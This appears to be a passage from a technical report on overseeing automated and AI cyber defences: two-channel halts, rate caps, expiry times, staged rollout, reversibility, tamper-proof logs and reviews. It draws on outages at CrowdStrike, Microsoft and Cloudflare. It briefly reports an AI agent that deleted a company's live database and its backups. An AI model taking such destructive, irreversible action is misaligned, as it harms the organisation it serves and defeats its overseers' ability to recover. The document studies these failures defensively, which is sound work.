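Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting the system, and want the halt to reduce the system's authority without giving attackers a new way in. One channel could be a stop command to the gateway, and the other could be a network administrator revoking the gateway's credentials from a separate console. If each channel fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, the supervisor has no way to halt the system 0.25% of the time. If both channels also rely on a login service that is down 2% of the time, that figure rises to about 2.2%.

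Stopping and undoing should be separate commands. The stop command should cancel queued actions but leave existing containment in place, because reconnecting every machine at once could let real ransomware spread.

Kang and colleagues propose two measures of how quickly people can correct a mistake. Override latency is the delay before a qualified person overrides an action. Their test compares the 95th percentile of this delay with a time limit. Recovery completion time runs from the start of the rollback until the network is back in a safe state. If a rehearsal fails or recovery exceeds its own time limit, the system loses its authority to act alone until the team has retested it. Organisations set both limits.

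The team should measure the time to override from when the system acts, because measuring from the alert leaves out the time before anyone noticed the action.

### Three failures of automatic defences

Three companies have explained how their own security tools disrupted customers. Two of the disruptions came from faulty updates and one from a mass false alarm. None involved an AI agent independently deciding to take a harmful action.

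On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to the Windows version of its security software. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one rule checked a 21st input field, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing field. Several earlier updates had worked because none checked that field. The program that validated the rules missed the error because it also expected 21 inputs. CrowdStrike says these rules are separate from the AI models in its software.

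On 18 April 2025, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without a new password check. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked. BleepingComputer (2025) reported that the alerts automatically locked users out. Administrators at first blamed a new Microsoft program that had appeared in their systems minutes earlier and was designed to revoke leaked credentials.

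Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each web request comes from a bot. Every few minutes, its software generates a file listing the features the model uses. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates and pushed it past the limit of 200 features. Cloudflare (2025) explained that this crashed the software that routes customers' traffic. An older version of that software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had set it to block bots also blocked real visitors.

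| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Microsoft, April 2025 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 8 million Windows systems | Accounts at many organisations, total unpublished | Most of its core traffic |
| Time to diagnosis | No separate figure, but the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes | Unpublished | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Time to recovery | Five days for over 97% of installations, ten for about 99% | Unpublished | About 3 hours for most traffic, 5 hours 40 minutes for everything |
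| Main changes | Staged rollout, more checks, customer control over updates | None made public | Gradual rollout with automatic reversal, fallback to the last working file |

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected machines that had not yet received the update but did not fix those already stuck in a reboot loop. A team that measures rollback only by how fast it withdraws a bad instruction would record 78 minutes and overlook the days of repairs. The number of crashed machines comes from TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, and the recovery figures come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

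Microsoft's explanation has the most gaps. The company dated the alerts to the morning of 20 April, but *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that an administrator's audit log showed the action against his account at 05:01 UTC on 19 April. Microsoft's service health dashboard showed him no problem. He regained access by resetting his password, while Microsoft told other customers to mark the affected users as safe. Microsoft promised them a post-incident review but does not appear to have published it. Organisations that rely on a supplier's defence therefore need their own monitoring and an emergency administrator account that the supplier's automatic lockout cannot block.

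At Cloudflare, an automated test detected the problem within about three minutes, but staff then spent two hours pursuing the wrong explanations. Good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. The company's status page, which runs on someone else's equipment, also went down by coincidence. Staff began restoring an older file at 13:37, and most traffic was back at 14:30. Those 53 minutes are the recovery time by Kang and colleagues' definition, though customers had been cut off for about three hours.

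Cloudflare might have recovered sooner if staff had reversed recent automatic changes without waiting to understand the cause. Reversal has risks, since an attacker may want the defenders to remove a new protection. But when a defence has changed shortly before an outage, going back to its last working version is often a reasonable first step.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed for repairs. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a bot check that had also failed. This is good evidence for access channels that don't depend on the systems that might fail. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services, and in April 2026 more than 200 staff practised using it.

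### Whether an AI defender has done this

There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2026 in which an AI defender caused comparable harm through its own choice of action. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few organisations let them act alone and companies don't have to publish every mistake.

Two reported incidents involved harmful automatic actions, but neither is known to have involved an AI cyber defence. In *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (2026), Alger reports that an agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, but the agent was not defending a network. In May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. InfoQ (2026) notes that Google has not publicly explained why, so outsiders cannot tell whether an AI system, or even a security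 tool, made the decision.

### Rate caps and total limits

A supervisor can't stop a mistake until she notices it, so the organisation should limit how much harm the system can do before then. If a system wrongly isolates 20 machines a minute and nobody notices for ten minutes, it cuts off 200 machines. A cap of two a minute would reduce that to 20. Requiring the system to refer the decision to a person after ten isolations in total would reduce it to ten.

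The total limit also helps the supervisor notice unusual activity sooner. At 20 machines a minute, the system reaches the limit in half a minute, so she receives the referral nine and a half minutes before she would otherwise have noticed.

Both limits allow more harm when the attack is real. Suppose ransomware has infected 40 machines, and each minute it infects one new machine for every ten that are infected and still connected. The system then isolates as many infected machines as it is allowed to. The table compares the harm after ten minutes in a false alarm and in a real attack.

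| Limit | False alarm: machines wrongly isolated | Real attack: machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic isolation | 0 | 104 |
| 20 a minute, no total limit | 200 | 47 |
| 2 a minute | 20 | 92 |
| 20 a minute, referral after 10, approval after 3 minutes | 10 | 59 |
| 20 a minute, referral after 10, no answer | 10 | 90 |

The cap of two isolations a minute is too low to contain this attack. In the first minute the ransomware infects four new machines while the system isolates two, and the gap widens every minute. A total limit leads to only 12 more infections than unlimited isolation if someone approves further isolations three minutes into the attack, but 43 more if nobody answers, so it works best when enough staff are available to approve them. In the model, the system finds infected machines perfectly and the ransomware never runs out of targets, so real results could differ in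 either direction.

An organisation can base the limit on how quickly its staff can restore machines. If two people can each restore a machine in five minutes and the organisation will tolerate a 30-minute disruption, they can restore 12 machines in time. A limit of ten machines leaves a small margin.

An intruder may also trigger ten false isolations to use up the limit before attacking. Separate limits for laptops, servers and each site make this harder. After it reaches a limit, the system should still be able to use milder measures, such as slowing suspicious accounts.

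On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare had a failure much like the worked example, though it involved neither a security tool nor an AI agent. An automatic clean-up task was supposed to remove customers' address blocks that were waiting for deletion. Because of a bug, it requested every block instead and withdrew about 1,100 of them from the internet in 50 minutes, or 22 a minute (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). At that rate, a total limit of ten withdrawals would have stopped it in under half a minute.

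Cloudflare knew of a problem after 17 minutes, paged the responsible team eight minutes later, and stopped the task 25 minutes after that. If the withdrawals came at a steady rate, about two thirds happened after the company knew of the problem. Cloudflare plans to add an automatic circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too widely. The task was part of the programme to make Cloudflare's changes safer, so work meant to improve safety needs limits too.

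### Expiry times

Temporary defences tend to become permanent because people forget to remove them. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes emergency protections that outlasted their usefulness and began to block legitimate users.

A block with an expiry time ends automatically unless new evidence justifies renewing it. A system that blocks 50 new addresses a day will have 18,250 blocked after a year if none of the blocks expire, and some of those addresses will by then belong to other people. If each block lasts 24 hours, only about 50 are active at any time.

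An intruder can wait for a block to expire and try again. The system can double the block's duration each time, up to a maximum, after which a person decides whether to keep it. When the isolation period ends for a machine that may still be infected, the system should prompt a review instead of reconnecting it automatically.

### Staged rollout

A new policy, rule or model for the defence should first go to a small group of machines, then to larger groups if nothing breaks. If CrowdStrike had stopped its update after it reached 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million.

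The first group should include every important kind of machine. A trial on 50 laptops will not show what a new policy does to a file server. The team also has to wait long enough for a fault to appear. CrowdStrike's fault crashed machines almost at once, so an hour's wait would probably have exposed it, but a policy that misclassifies the monthly payroll run as an attack may look safe for four weeks.

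Waiting between stages of a rollout leaves the remaining machines without the new protection, which is dangerous if attackers are already exploiting the flaw it addresses. Cloudflare used to send configuration changes to its whole network within seconds for this reason, but concluded in its December 2025 plan that this speed is rarely necessary. For an urgent update, a team can shorten the stages and still start with a small group of machines.

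The defence also needs a safe way to fail if a bad update gets through. Cloudflare's software now keeps the old bot-detection file if it cannot read the new one. If there is no old file, the software lets traffic through without bot detection, because the company prefers reduced protection to an outage. A bank might prefer an outage for a payment system. An adaptive defence that cannot load its new policy could go back to the old one, or stop taking new actions and leave its existing blocks in place.

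### Actions that only look reversible

The Computer Weekly opinion article *Assume autonomy* argues that quick rollback makes automated defence workable at scale. Yet Railway needed about eight hours to restore its services even though Google Cloud reversed the suspension of its account within seven minutes of an emergency request, according to webhosting.today (2026).

The suspension also affected machines that Google did not control. Railway ran some customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware. That software kept running, but the system that supplied network routes to it was on Google's cloud. As cached routes expired, those customers went offline too (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). An inventory of only the machines in the suspended account would have missed these customers.

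Harm can be even harder to undo when an automatic action disrupts the monitoring or control of a physical process. Suppose a hospital's defence isolates the server that passes alarms from bedside monitors to the nurses' station. Staff can reconnect it in five minutes, but a patient whose alarm nobody heard may already have suffered lasting harm. In a chemical plant, isolating a controller for five minutes could ruin a batch that needs a steady temperature, or create a danger if no separate safety system takes over.

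An action is reversible in practice only if the machine is back in service before its absence becomes unsafe. If a nurses' station can safely miss alarms for only 30 seconds, and staff need five minutes to notice that the server has been isolated and reconnect it, isolating the server counts as irreversible for oversight purposes. Someone responsible for the patients or the plant should then approve the action before it is taken, or agree beforehand to a narrower measure, such as cutting the server's outside connections but leaving the link between the monitors and the nurses' station.

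Undoing several actions can be harder than undoing one. In Cloudflare's February incident, many customers could restore their address blocks with a switch, but the task had also deleted the settings of about 300 blocks. Engineers finished restoring those settings more than four hours after stopping the task. Before it acts, the defence should save the affected settings somewhere it cannot delete them. The agent that erased the company's database also erased the backups, so the company could not use them to restore it.

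Restoring everything at once can cause another outage. When Cloudflare recovered in November 2025, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel for much of the next hour. Staff who have to reconnect 200 machines should do it in groups, starting with essential services that they have checked for infection.

### Logs that show who and what was responsible

After an incident, investigators need to know more than which command ran. Kang and colleagues want the log to link every action to the versions of the model, instructions, policy and playbook that produced it. A complete record of the file server's isolation might look like this.

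| What the log records | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The rename alert, file samples and the copy of the change calendar that the system read |
| Software | Versions of the model, its instructions, the policy and the detection rules |
| Choices | Isolating the server, freezing the account or slowing it, with the system's confidence in each |
| Authority | The version of the envelope, the approver's name and the screen she saw |
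| Result | When the command took effect, any override, and when users could work again |

If a defence uses a language model, the log must include the model's output. The same model can give different answers to the same input, so rerunning it later may not reproduce the decision.

The log also has to be safe from both the agent and an intruder. Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way connection for serious actions, so that the defence can send records to the store but cannot change them. They also use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it:

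*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*entry<sub>n</sub>*, *h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

*H* is a function whose result changes unpredictably when its input changes. Changing one old entry therefore breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate every code, so the organisation should regularly send the latest code to a separate system.

Kang and colleagues measure completeness as the share of required records that are available after an incident, with a default pass mark of 95%. A log with 19 of 20 required records therefore passes, even if the missing record is the approver's name and nobody can tell who authorised the action. Some records should be mandatory whatever the overall percentage.

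The log also helps investigators divide responsibility. Under Kang and colleagues' framework, they ask which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or detected the failure. The organisation that runs the defence is responsible for a badly written envelope or missing logs, the vendor for an unsafe model or playbook update, and the infrastructure provider for records it failed to deliver. If a vendor changed the model on Tuesday and the wrongful isolations began on Wednesday, investigators can start from the version numbers, though these do not prove that the update caused the isolations.

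An approver should not be judged at fault just because her name is in the log. If the request didn't mention payroll and gave her four minutes to decide during a busy night, much of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the request and planned the staffing.

### How a review should change the envelope

After a harmful action, the system should lose its authority to repeat that kind of action until a review is finished. The review should lead to changes in whatever allowed the harm.

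If a mistaken action was inside the authorised envelope, the envelope was too wide. The organisation can narrow it by removing an asset, a time period, a type of data or an action, or by lowering a limit. If the action was outside the envelope, the gateway failed to enforce it, so narrowing the envelope will not help. The team should suspend all automatic actions through that gateway until it has found the fault. If the supervisor noticed the mistake but could not stop it in time, the organisation should improve the halt mechanism or the staffing. If the rollback took too long, the action should require human approval until a rehearsal of the rollback succeeds.

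Kang and colleagues would also suspend the system's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical machines. The organisation should set the limit beforehand, such as two wrongful server isolations in 90 days, because it may otherwise explain away each mistake separately.

A review can also expand what the system may do without approval. Suppose the system can isolate up to ten machines on its own, and real ransomware infected dozens of laptops while it waited for permission to isolate an eleventh. The organisation might raise the limit for laptops but keep it at ten for servers. The organisation should first replay earlier attacks and false alarms on its copy of the network, because a rule written in response to one incident, such as an exception for migrations, can make another worse.

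Each change should have a named owner, a new version number and a date for the next review. The old version should remain in the log so investigators can judge an earlier action by the rules that applied when the system took it.
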